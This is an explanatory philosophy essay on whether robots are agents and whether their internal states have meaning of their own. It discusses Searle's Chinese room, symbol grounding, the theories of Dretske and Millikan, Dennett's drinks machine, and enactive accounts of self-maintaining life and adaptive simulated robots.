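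5. When it was inside the shape, it kept moving until it was about to leave the shape or came up against a stopped robot with the same number. Then it stopped for good.

The robots took about twelve hours to form a shape. Slow robots caused traffic jams, and the finished shapes were slightly warped, but nobody had to intervene. A stuck robot could detect that its distances to its neighbours had stopped changing as they should, and then restart its motors or signal to the others to go around it.

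The swarm does pool some information. Its coordinate system depends on measurements from many robots, like the map on Ismael's ship. But the robots use it only to work out their own positions, not to decide what the whole swarm should do. A person had already decided that by loading the picture.

Giving half the robots a picture of a star and the other half a picture of a letter K would make this obvious. Each robot would keep following its rules, and the result would presumably be a muddle. The robots can detect a stuck neighbour, but unlike Ana's committee, they would not notice that they disagreed about the shape, and they have no way of settling on one.

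### Which kind of centre does each have?

| | A place | A function | A standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | The brain for selecting actions, but the arms for their details | Yes, shared between brain and arms | Unknown |
| Split-brain patient | None for the whole body | Divided in perception, disputed in action | One, two or partly shared |
| Healthy human brain | None that researchers have established | Yes, if the workspace theory is right | Yes |
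| Committee | None needed, since members could vote by post | Yes, its procedure | Disputed |
| Kilobot swarm | None | None for the whole swarm | No sign of one |

The argument for counting robots as agents works if "centre" means a place. Anyone who denies that the cup robot is an agent because no single component controls it would have to deny that people are agents too.

If "centre" means a function that combines information or settles conflicts, most of these examples seem to have one. The octopus combines sight and touch to choose what an arm does, and the committee has a procedure for settling its contradictions. Split-brain patients are the hardest case, but on the two-agent reading each hemisphere may still perform the function for itself. Only the swarm clearly lacks it, and few people would call the swarm itself an agent. These examples support treating robots like Figure's as agents,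 since they divide the function among several networks. They don't support the same conclusion about Herbert, the can-collecting robot, because no part of it pooled information.

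## Would a control centre give a robot's states a meaning of their own?

The committee's word "safe" could get its meaning from the committee's members, but the cup robot has no members. If its states are about cups without anyone giving them that meaning, the meaning must come from some other feature of the robot. One suggestion is that it comes from a control centre.

### Searle moves into the robot

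In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knew no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming papers a story and some questions, and they call his papers answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the story. A computer running these rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand the story either. He accepted that machines can think, since he took the brain to be a machine that does, but he claimed that running a program is never enough for thought.

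Researchers at Yale replied that the program needed a body. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected with actual hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work as "the robot's homunculus". Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He thought none of the robot's states would be about anything.

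Suppose he took over from the cup robot's three networks and could work fast enough. When the cup slips, one number on his desk changes. He looks it up and writes down another number, which makes the fingers tighten, but he doesn't know that there is a cup.

This robot has about as good a control centre as anyone could ask for. All its information reaches one man, and he works out every command. He even has beliefs and intentions, although they are about rules and paper. If Searle is right that the robot's states mean nothing, the sufficiency inference fails. His argument goes like this:

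1. Searle could run any program that controls a robot by following its rules.
2. He could do this without understanding the symbols.
3. The robot understands the symbols only if its controller does.
4. So the robot could run any program without understanding the symbols.
5. So running a program is not enough for a robot to understand anything.

The story makes it plausible that Searle wouldn't understand the symbols. But it doesn't support the premise that the robot understands only what its controller understands, and without that premise we can't conclude from Searle's ignorance that the robot doesn't understand them either.

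### Can the whole understand what its controller doesn't?

Defenders of the systems reply reject this premise. They argue that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, his notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point about their own brains, which understand English even though none of their neurons does.

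Searle found it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese when the man alone did not. He also argued that if the man memorised the rules and the symbols, did all the work in his head and left the room, the system would contain nothing that wasn't in him. The man would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

But this assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block think memorising the program would produce something like a second personality. If someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be the ones Searle would give in English.

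Searle fairly objected to the systems reply that his stomach also processes information under some description, so anyone who credits the memorised program with understanding has to explain why the stomach has none. The systems reply therefore shows that Searle's argument is incomplete, but not that the room understands anything.

Searle's rejoinder that a man could memorise the rule book is also weaker against a robot than against a room, because the man can't memorise a camera or a set of fingers. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended the comparison of minds with computers, accepted in his 1980 reply that running a program was not sufficient for having beliefs. He thought a robot might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections with the world, and that a little man shuffling symbols in its head was the wrong connection. That this connection fails doesn't show that every other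 one would.

The encyclopedia adds a case in which the controller isn't the agent. If the giant robot smashed much of Tokyo while Searle followed his rules, he wouldn't be guilty of the destruction, because he wouldn't be the one doing it. Cole also imagines a single program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean, with different memories and beliefs in each language. If there were any minds here, there would seem to be two, sharing one controller.

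Whether or not the systems reply succeeds, a robot's states don't get their meaning from what its controller understands. If those states are about things, we have to look for the explanation in how they are connected with those things.

### Learning "cup" from a dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a computer to someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, so a learner who knew none of them could go from entry to entry for ever without finding out what any of them meant. The problem is how a system's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on the meanings in our heads.

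In Harnad's solution, a system would keep something like copies of its sensory input, which would let it tell whether two things look alike. It would also have detectors, inborn or learned, for the features that distinguish cups, for example, from other things. The name "cup" would get its meaning from this ability to sort cups from other things, and the system could then define new names by combining ones grounded in this way. In Harnad's example, someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse".

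Searle would answer that sensors only send the computer more symbols. In a digital robot, a camera image is indeed a set of numbers, so grounding can't require a robot to do without symbols. For grounding, it matters that the numbers depend on what is in front of the camera and that the robot's use of "cup" depends on those numbers. This dependence holds even though the man in the robot doesn't know about it.

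Harnad himself came to think that a grounded robot could still lack the feeling of understanding. Grounding alone also doesn't settle what a robot's states are about, because they depend on many things besides cups.

### Reaching for a bowl

Suppose the robot has an internal "cup here" state that usually comes on when a cup is in view and makes the robot reach. The state then comes on in front of a small bowl, and the robot reaches for the bowl. We want to say the state was wrong. But if a state were about whatever brings it on, this one would be about cups and small bowls, and it would have been right.

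In the 1980s the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state can be wrong once learning has given it a job. He began with natural indicators, such as tree rings. They indicate a tree's age because, in normal conditions, there wouldn't be that many rings unless the tree were that old. An animal or robot contains many states that indicate things in this way without affecting what it does. Learning can connect one of them to an action. If reaching is rewarded when the "cup here" state is on, learning strengthens the link between that state and the arm. The state then causes reaching because it indicated cups, and indicating cups becomes its job. If a bowl turns the state on, it fails at that job and is therefore wrong.

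The metal strip in a thermostat also has a function, but it got that function from an engineer, who connected it to the boiler because she knew that it bends with the temperature. Dretske concluded that the strip's meaning comes from her purposes. If he is right, the heating controller from the first section is a counterexample to the sufficiency inference, because it has a control centre but its states did not get their functions through its own learning.

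There is a better case that the cup robot's states have a meaning of their own, because training strengthens and weakens the links between those states and the robot's movements. But training on recordings of remote operators, which Figure used in 2025, rewards a network for moving as the operator moved, whether or not the robot ends up holding a cup. A state that we expect to indicate a cup might therefore have the job of indicating things that an operator would reach for.

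It is also hard to say what the state indicated during training. If no bowls appeared, the state indicated both cups and objects with a cup-like outline, because the two always came together. Dretske would have to say which of them explains why training strengthened the link, and the training data might not support one answer over the other.

Ruth Millikan explains what a state means by looking at the part that uses it, which she calls the state's consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Even if many slaps are false alarms, a slap means danger, because diving in response to slaps helped the beavers' ancestors only when there was danger. For Millikan, a state is about whatever must be true for its consumer to do its job in the way that explains why the consumer exists.

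Whether the state was correct about the bowl then depends on the consumer. Perhaps only the hand uses the state, and training kept the hand's settings because they closed the fingers around objects of a certain width. If the bowl is that wide, the state was correct. But if a routine for serving tea uses the state, the state was wrong, because the routine requires something that a person can drink hot tea from without burning her fingers, and the bowl doesn't meet that requirement.

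A shared central consumer would make the content of the robot's state more specific. If a central process used the same state to grip things, pour tea, tell the owner what is on the counter and choose a cupboard, it would need an object that suits all four tasks, and few things other than cups do. Sharing the state could also help the robot discover mistakes. If tea spilled from a shallow bowl, for example, the robot would have a reason to put the bowl in a different cupboard.

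But the centre would be refining a meaning the state already had. If Millikan is right, the state of a hand with its own consumer is about something, even if only things of a certain width. The beavers in her example don't share a controller, since one animal makes the signal and others use it. So on her theory we can't infer that a control centre is necessary for meaning, and we can't on Dretske's either. Suppose someone rebuilt Herbert, the can-collecting robot, so that it learned which laser readings led to a can in its hand. Its can-detecting state would acquire a function, although Herbert would still have no control centre.

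Both theories make meaning depend on the past, which many philosophers find hard to accept. If a freak accident produced an exact duplicate of the trained cup robot, the duplicate would fetch cups just as well, but on both theories its states wouldn't be about anything. A more ordinary version of the problem arises when a factory loads the same trained network into a thousand robots. Millikan allows a copy to inherit its job from the original. Dretske tied meaning to what an individual has learned, so it is less clear whether the states of a robot that has learned nothing itself would have meaning on his theory.

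### A robot that paints cubes

In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, Tekülve and Schöner (2024) designed an artificial agent around Searle's classification of intentional states, which has six kinds of state and two directions of fit. Perceptions, memories and beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to come to fit intentions and desires.

The agent is a simulated vehicle with an arm in a virtual world of coloured blocks. Tall blocks serve as paint buckets and small cubes as canvases. Painting a cube changes its colour according to arbitrary rules, which the agent learns by trying. The agent then uses these rules to give a cube the colour it "desires".

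| Kind of state | Direction of fit | What it is in the painting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | State to world | Activity for the colour, height and place of the block it is attending to |
| Memory | State to world | Activity revived from the trace that an earlier perception left |
| Belief | State to world | A node that links a paint colour, a cube colour and the resulting colour |
| Intention in action | World to state | Driving to a place, reaching, or recalling where something is |
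| Prior intention | World to state | A plan to collect paint and then apply it |
| Desire | World to state | A fixed colour |

Most of these states are peaks of activity in simulated sheets of neurons. In a sheet that represents colour, the activity u at colour x changes over time t as follows:

τ u̇(x, t) = −u(x, t) + h + Σ sᵢ(x, t) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′

Here τ sets the speed of change, h is a resting level below zero, and the s terms are inputs, for example from the camera. The integral adds the influence of activity at other colours, x′. The function σ lets activity contribute only when it is near or above a threshold, and ω is positive for similar colours and negative for very different ones. Once an input pushes activity at some colour over the threshold, neighbouring neurons excite one another and inhibit the rest. The resulting peak is stable against noise and can sometimes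 outlast the input that caused it.

Because intentions are stable, they need something to end them. Each intention sends a prediction of its result to a second node, which Tekülve and Schöner call its condition of satisfaction. When the robot perceives the predicted result, this node becomes active and switches the intention off. Another node can switch off an intention that fails.

In one simulation, the robot's goal was to get yellow paint, and its memory held four blocks: a purple bucket, a purple cube, a yellow cube and a yellow bucket. The cues "yellow" and "tall" together picked out the yellow bucket, and the robot drove to it. In a recording of a whole painting task, the robot needed a cube of a particular colour but failed to retrieve one from memory, which triggered a search. The first block of the right colour was a bucket, so the robot rejected it because of its height and kept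 searching until it found a cube to paint.

Tekülve and Schöner describe a few simulations of this kind and give no success rates. They admit that the robot's goals were "entirely trivial and static". But the work shows that one system built from simple neural parts can keep the six roles distinct and move between them in a sensible order. Some of its states can also be wrong. For instance, a perceptual peak may remain after the object has changed, until another process detects the change.

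Searle would still deny that any of these states was about paint. A computer solved the equations, so a person could have solved them with a pencil without knowing what they were for. In 1980 Searle had already considered a program that simulated every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

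Searle could also object to the borrowed vocabulary. For him, an intention to turn a cube purple is satisfied only if the cube turns purple. In the simulation, the "condition of satisfaction" is the activity of a node in the robot's own control system. Suppose the nozzle were empty and someone switched on a purple lamp at the moment of spraying. The robot's colour detector would presumably respond and end the intention, but the cube would still be blue. Tekülve and Schöner acknowledge that they have turned a logical notion into a description of a process, so this isn't an engineering flaw, but it means that the node's activity can't be what gives the intention its meaning.

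Dretske's theory gives more support to the idea that the robot's states have a meaning of their own, and perhaps the most support in the case of its beliefs. The robot's designers connected the camera to the sheet for colour, but the nodes for the painting rules got their links from the robot's own experience. However, the robot was learning about the colours of a virtual world.

### Do today's models meet the conditions?

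For the large models in current robots, the answer still rests mostly on argument. In 2023 the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied theories like Dretske's and Millikan's to language models. They argued that some models could have states about the world, especially models that developers had adjusted using people's ratings of their answers. Such ratings can favour a state because it tracks how things are. If they are right, a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning.

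Miller's University of Amsterdam thesis, *An Eye for an 'I'* (2025), gives the body more importance. Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents, but proposes that sensing and handling things would let them ground meaning in first-hand experience. One piece of evidence is a model that had learned Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, the model struggled, while people adapted quickly. Miller takes this to suggest that the model hadn't learned the kind of representation that people learn. Perhaps its states were about patterns on the screen rather than a paddle. One old game-playing model is weak evidence about the robots of 2026, but a similar test could be run on the cup robot by changing the colour of the counter or turning the cups upside down.

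On these theories, the difference in how Google's and Figure's robots learned may matter more than how centralised they are. Movement errors helped to shape the code that Figure's planner uses, so if the code for "cup" survived training because it helped to bring hands to cups, there is a fairly direct case that it is about cups. Google's orchestrator is closer to a control centre, but it instructs the action model in English, and people had settled what "jacket" means long before. Mollo and Millière's argument allows that the orchestrator's states may also have meanings of their own, but being in charge would not be the source of those meanings.

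### Whose purposes are they?

Engineers decide what a robot's training rewards. A sceptic can therefore accept that training gives the robot's states a function but still insist that the function really belongs to the engineers.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* (Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi) uses the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist, to argue that machines have no agency of their own. Ted rigs his gun with strings so that it fires when anyone opens his door. If it kills the postman, we should lock up Ted, not the strings. Ted then builds an armed robot that recognises faces and adds anyone he talks to at the door in a normal tone to its list of friends. When a substitute postman walks into the yard, the robot kills him without malfunctioning. It would be sensible to scrap the robot but absurd to punish it. The paper concludes that the robot's agency, like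 that of the strings, is derived from Ted's, and that the same must be true of every machine, because every machine has a designer. This is supposed to include machines that learn from reward, whose agency would come from whoever gives the rewards.

The example shows whom to blame, which is a different question from who acted. If Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers, we would blame Ted for the postman's injuries, but the dog would still have bitten the postman. The dog would also have seen him, and Ted's training wouldn't make that perception Ted's.

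Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, thinks that one of the sceptics' best arguments sets too high a standard for intention. In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming one means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing it. She held that following rules could never give a machine the first-person perspective that such a thought requires. Berkich replies that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose seconds he needed to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, which doesn't require a person to think of herself as "I". On that account, she acts with an intention if a favourable attitude towards some result and a belief that the action will bring it about together cause the action in the right way.

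Baker also assumed that a machine has only the information its programmer provides. Berkich compares this idea of a machine to a wind-up toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disc. Real robots are more like a car that detects obstacles and cuts new notches to get around them. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, for example, but the rovers mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-formation, and he admits that it would take further argument to show that a machine can have beliefs and attitudes at all. He answers one objection to machine intentions but doesn't explain what would make a rover's map be about Mars.

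Dennett doubts that anything has original intentionality, machines included. He describes a drinks machine, the "two-bitser", whose coin detector enters a certain state when it receives an American quarter. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where its new owners use it to accept a local coin that it can't tell from a quarter. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but the state now correctly registers the Panamanian coin, which would have counted as an error before the move. The meaning of the robot's "cup here" state could change in the same way. If the owner sold the robot to a restaurant that used it to collect small bowls, reaching for a bowl would no longer be a mistake. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what such a state really means.

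Dennett has another story for the sceptic who accepts this about drinks machines but thinks human beliefs are different. Suppose you want to live to see the 25th century, so you hibernate in a capsule and build a robot to protect it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots. You can't foresee its circumstances, so you design it to set its own goals as they change. Centuries later it may be doing things you never imagined. The sceptic has to say that its purposes are still only yours. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe people as survival machines too, built by natural selection to preserve their genes. If the robot's purposes are second-hand because it was designed for the benefit of something else, so are ours.

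The comparison has a weak point, because a robot's designer has purposes she can pass on to it, while natural selection has no purposes at all. Millikan would take this to show that our states have original intentionality, since their functions don't come from anyone's interpretation. The comparison does count against the simpler claim that nothing can have purposes of its own if it got them from something else. Children get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and those goals are still their own.

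It matters more whether the meaning of the robot's states still depends on how somebody uses them. The drinks machine can't find out that a coin is the wrong one, but the restaurant's robot might discover its error if it kept learning and its attempts to lift bowls by a missing handle kept failing. Its own failures would then help determine what counted as a mistake, whatever the owner had in mind. Some philosophers think even this isn't enough unless the failures threaten the robot's own survival.

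A control centre may matter more for owning a purpose than for having meaningful states. The robot with the capsule has to weigh your safety against its own need for fuel and repairs. If a control centre considered all of these together, the robot might abandon a goal you had given it. The painting robot couldn't do that, because its goal is one fixed colour. But a robot would already need a state about its designer's goal in order to give that goal up, so the meaning couldn't come from its power to choose.

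## Does agency depend on a self-maintaining body and not on a controller?

Enactive accounts ground agency and meaning in a system's activity of maintaining itself. A bacterium breaks down if it goes without food for long enough, but the cup robot would still be the same robot after a month in a cupboard with a flat battery. Nor would it be harmed by dropping every cup it picks up. If these accounts are right, a better controller won't make the robot an agent, because its body doesn't maintain itself.

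Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas for the idea that agency depends on a self-maintaining body rather than a controller. Jonas argued that purpose requires a "center of concern", which he thought only a being that must keep acting in order to exist could have. This differs from a control centre because the concern belongs to the whole organism. He was objecting to contemporaries who explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, as when a torpedo senses its target and corrects its course. He thought sensing and moving weren't enough for purpose.

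### A bacterium swims towards sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and swims off in a random new direction. Its receptors let it compare the current sugar level with the level a few seconds ago. When the level is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it. Over many runs it drifts towards the sugar, although it has no map and can't choose its next direction.

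Inside a cell, chemical reactions use sugar to build new parts, including the membrane. The membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. A tornado also keeps its shape for a while, but Stapleton and Froese (2016) suggest in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment* that it only rearranges existing material, whereas a cell makes new components.

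Varela later introduced a broader notion, operational closure, because people had started to call social institutions autopoietic. A network is operationally closed if each of its processes depends on at least one other process in the network and helps to sustain at least one other. It can still need things from outside, such as food. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, add precariousness, which means that the processes would run down without the network, even if the physical conditions stayed the same. A membrane soon fails without a metabolism to repair it, whereas a motor taken out of the cup robot will still turn after years on a shelf.

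These properties alone give a cell a crude standard, by which anything that doesn't destroy it is fine. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. Every living system can survive within a certain range of conditions. An adaptive system can register whether it is heading towards the edge of that range and, at least sometimes, act to turn back. Low sugar can then be worse for the bacterium than plenty of sugar, even if it survives both. Enactivists call this kind of evaluation "sense-making". Sugar is food only because of the way the bacterium maintains itself.

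### Three conditions

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used these ideas to define an agent as an individual that is a source of its own activity (interactional asymmetry) and acts according to its own norms (normativity). The cup robot can be compared with a simpler machine, such as a vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger when its battery runs low.

To have individuality, a system must set its own boundary, as a cell does by making its membrane. Stapleton and Froese argue that ordinary laboratory robots don't do this, because observers decide where the robot ends. An engineer could count the cup robot's charging dock as part of it, or treat the two robots that made a bed together as one system, and neither choice would be a mistake. The vacuum cleaner doesn't set its own boundary either, because it maintains its battery level but doesn't make or replace any of its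 parts.

Interactional asymmetry separates acting from being moved. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2025) repeats the 2009 paper's example of a cat moving her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm. The movement is good for the kitten, but the kitten isn't the source of it. Both robots seem to do better than the kitten, since one walks to the counter and the other drives to its charger. But Stapleton and Froese require the whole agent to regulate the interaction, not just a poorly connected subsystem. A robot that isn't an individual can't meet this stricter condition.

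Normativity requires that an action can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's own self-maintenance. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease starts inside her body, but it can't succeed or fail by such a standard, so it isn't her action. The cup robot succeeds when the cup arrives, but its makers and owner set that standard. The robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because a flat battery would stop everything it does. Froese and Ziemke answer that such a robot just sits idle until someone recharges it.

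Froese and Ziemke also discuss EcoBot-II, a robot that gets its electricity from microbes that digest unrefined organic matter. The microbes can die, but the robot doesn't make them or itself, so Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that the system is a partnership between robot and microbes. They then imagine a version that gets all its fuel by foraging, which would keep alive the microbes that power it. This loop might count as a self-maintaining system, but the robot itself would not.

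The philosopher Pim Haselager observed in 2005 that roboticists usually use "autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out tasks without help, while philosophers use it to mean the ability to choose one's own goals. This difference often leads engineers and philosophers to misunderstand each other. A vacuum cleaner that looked after a house for a year would be highly autonomous in the first sense but not at all in the second. Haselager thought the two sides might find common ground by asking what makes a goal one's own. His answer was the body's continuing effort to keep itself stable. If he is right, none of the tasks the cup robot's planner chooses would be the robot's own goal, even if it had a thousand to choose from.

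### What holds the agent together

Ismael holds that a system becomes one agent by pooling information from its parts and making decisions for the whole. Enactivists think a bacterium is already one thing before anything coordinates its swimming, because its processes sustain one another. None of those processes has to represent or control the others.

Di Paolo and Iizuka think that adding a controller can even take a designer further from building an autonomous agent, because a system is not self-determined if one part controls the rest. They demonstrate this with a variant of Beer's circle-catching agent. An external signal set which shape it should catch (0 for circles, 1 for diamonds), and the best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then connected the signal to a small circuit of two artificial neurons. The circuit oscillated until a shape came into view,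 then settled on a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, as if it were setting its own goals.

The circuit could just as well have sent its signal by remote control from another room. It was part of the agent only because the designers counted it as part. Some robots already have a planner on a distant server, so the same objection applies to them.

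Distance alone can't settle whether a controller is part of an agent. A machine in another room could pump a patient's blood through long tubes, and she would still be one agent. The stronger objection to counting a robot's remote planner as part of the agent is that the planner doesn't depend on the robot it controls. If a fire destroyed the robot's body, the planner would run exactly as before, but a bacterium's receptors don't outlast the bacterium for long.

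The contrast between a self-maintaining body and a controller is not sharp, because *E. coli* has something like a controller. Its clustered receptors combine signals from different attractants and repellents, and the result affects how often it tumbles, so the clusters function as a small control centre. Froese and Ziemke report an argument by Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno that adaptivity needs a dedicated mechanism of this sort, since whatever detects and corrects a harmful trend must be distinct from the process it corrects.

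So on the enactive account, an agent can have a controller, but the controller can't be what makes it an agent. Enactivists therefore reject the sufficiency inference, since on their view a controller outside a self-maintaining body would have no meaningful states. The bacterium, however, is a poor counterexample to the necessity inference. Although enactivists can deny that its receptors are the source of its meaning, they can't claim that it has meaning without any control centre.

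In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use, and isn't attracted to others that it can use. Its metabolism built the receptors, but they can steer it towards a chemical that doesn't benefit it. Stapleton and Froese count movement that works independently of metabolism as falling short of agency. On a strict reading, then, the standard example of a minimal agent may fail one of the three conditions in at least some of its swimming. On a looser reading, it is enough that the organism built the mechanism, so the bacterium still meets the condition.

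### The problem of meaning

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how to engineer an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They connect this with an old problem in artificial intelligence. Anything a robot knows might be relevant to its task, but it has to find what is relevant now without searching through everything. In such a search, a robot fetching a cup would have to check whether it matters that the oven is on, that the dog is asleep by the door and that it is Tuesday. Kiverstein and colleagues think organisms avoid the search because their needs already make some things stand out.

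Large models are now fairly good at identifying what matters for a task. Google's orchestrator, for example, used a weather forecast to choose a rain jacket for a traveller. But the jacket mattered to the traveller, and the robot would have been no worse off in the rain without it. The enactive objection is that nothing matters to the robot itself, so better planning can't answer it.

Froese and Ziemke propose two principles for designing artificial agents:

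1. The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
2. It must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it has to stay within.

Adding a number called "hunger", like the one in the Khepera robot, doesn't satisfy the first principle, because the designer chose what the number means and only behaviour depends on it. Froese and Ziemke call this principle the hard problem of enactive AI. To satisfy it, designers must create conditions in which an agent can build itself, instead of building the agent themselves. They think even artificial evolution, as usually practised, fails to satisfy the principle, because a person first has to specify the individuals that compete.

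The second principle is easier to pursue on its own if the designer sets the limits, and most experiments have done that.

### Robots that keep themselves stable

In 2000 Di Paolo published a simulation of a robot that moved towards lights. Each time it reached one, the light disappeared and another came on elsewhere. A small neural network controlled the robot, and each neuron had a range of acceptable firing rates. If a neuron's firing rate left that range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Artificial evolution favoured robots that found the lights while keeping their neurons within range.

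Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which had never happened during the robot's evolution. In the robots that recovered, the process went like this:

1. The robot turned away from the lights.
2. This pushed some neurons out of range.
3. Their incoming connections began to change.
4. The changes stopped when the neurons were back in range, and by then the robot was approaching lights again.

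No part of the robot detected the swapped sensors or selected a remedy, so its recovery is good evidence that a system can reorganise itself without a supervisor. But only some of the evolved robots recovered, those in which evolution had happened to link stable neurons with successful behaviour. A robot could also have regained stability while still missing the lights. The designer chose the acceptable range for the neurons, and the simulated robot would have gone on existing even if a neuron had stayed outside it forever.

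A later model by the same pair gave the robot two kinds of light, A and B, and gave each neuron two acceptable ranges, one for approaching each kind. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a rule that changes the connection from neuron i to neuron j by

Δw = c × zᵢ × p(zⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two firing rates and c is a constant set by evolution. The function p is zero in either acceptable range, so the connection stays as it is while neuron j is stable, and changes when it isn't.

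In a series of 100 trials with both lights present, the robot approached B for about the first 25, then A for about 35, and then switched again. To test how firm these preferences were, the researchers restarted it from various points in the series with the lights in different positions. At trial 20, it went to B in almost every arrangement. At trial 25, when it was about to switch, its choice depended on where the lights were. The robot alternated between sticking to a goal and being open to a new one, without a separate module making the choice.

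Di Paolo and Iizuka still don't consider this robot autonomous, because its body would persist whatever it did, the two ranges were fixed in advance, and light did nothing for the robot except affect its neurons. They present it only as a model that helps explain autonomy.

Another approach is to look for self-maintenance in behaviour. Kiverstein and colleagues call a robot's self-sustaining patterns of sensing and movement "sensorimotor autonomy", and hope that such patterns could ground norms much as metabolism does. Habits are the obvious candidate, since a habit lasts only as long as someone keeps repeating it. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran modelled habits in a simulated robot. As the robot moved, its controller recorded how its sensor and motor states were changing. Whenever the robot came near a recorded state again, the controller steered it in the same direction as before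 and strengthened the record. Records of states it didn't revisit faded. Under some conditions the robot developed patterns of movement that sustained themselves through its controller, body and surroundings.

These habits are precarious in a way that the robot isn't, because a habit disappears if the robot stops repeating it. But it is less clear that they give the robot a norm worth having. Nail-biting also sustains itself, yet a person who stops hasn't failed as a person. If the cup robot got into the habit of circling the kitchen table, we would still need an explanation of why losing that habit would be bad for the robot.

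In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage and regulate its condition. Unlike most robots, such a robot would have something to lose, but it still wouldn't make its own parts. Froese and Ziemke reported in 2009 that nobody had built a system that fully met both of their principles, and in 2022 Kiverstein and colleagues still described the first principle as difficult in practice.

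### Why should staying alive matter to meaning?

Sugar matters to a bacterium, but it doesn't follow that any state of the bacterium is about sugar. Vitamin C mattered to sailors long before anyone had a thought about it. People also think about many things that don't affect their survival, such as prime numbers and the weather in distant cities.

Enactivists can reply that they claim only that a being with nothing at stake couldn't have meaningful states. They aren't trying to explain each thought separately. Froese and Ziemke present their two conditions as necessary and leave open what else is needed. They also admit that the link between precarious life and a meaningful perspective isn't a logical one, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

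The best reason to link agency to a self-maintaining body may be that self-maintenance provides a standard of error that no user can change. When Dennett's drinks machine got new owners who wanted a different coin, accepting that coin stopped being a mistake. But a bacterium that swims towards one of Adler's useless chemicals gets no nourishment from it, whatever anyone wants. Its movement is an error from its own point of view, if it has one, and not just from ours.

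But Millikan's theory also counts this as an error, because of the receptor's history, whether or not the bacterium is in danger now. The theory could apply in the same way to a trained robot that reaches for a bowl. Mistakes are therefore possible without precariousness. Precariousness might explain why a mistake matters to the one who makes it, but many people would regard that as a question about caring or feeling, not aboutness.

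### Cells made of numbers

If a cell's organisation is what matters, perhaps a computer could supply it. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart designed a mathematical model of a cell with four kinds of component. Food particles, A, drift in through the membrane, whose inner surface helps them combine in pairs to make B. The membrane is made of C, which gradually decays into D. The D drifts away, leaving holes. When a B meets a hole, it turns into C and repairs the membrane.

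Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a similar cell in two dimensions and let its boundary shift. The cell moved towards higher concentrations of food because its membrane broke and mended more often on the side with less food. Unlike *E. coli*, it had no receptors or steering mechanism. If the cell counts as an agent, it is the clearest case so far of an agent without a control centre.

Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model can have the kind of autonomy it depicts. Closure is a relation between processes, so the material they run on shouldn't matter, and the simulated membrane does depend on the simulated reactions. Precariousness is harder to reproduce, since the cell is at risk only within the simulation. Its membrane decays because a programmer wrote a rule that makes it decay. Someone could pause the program, delete that rule or restore the cell from a backup, and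 the computer's memory would hold the pattern without the simulated metabolism.

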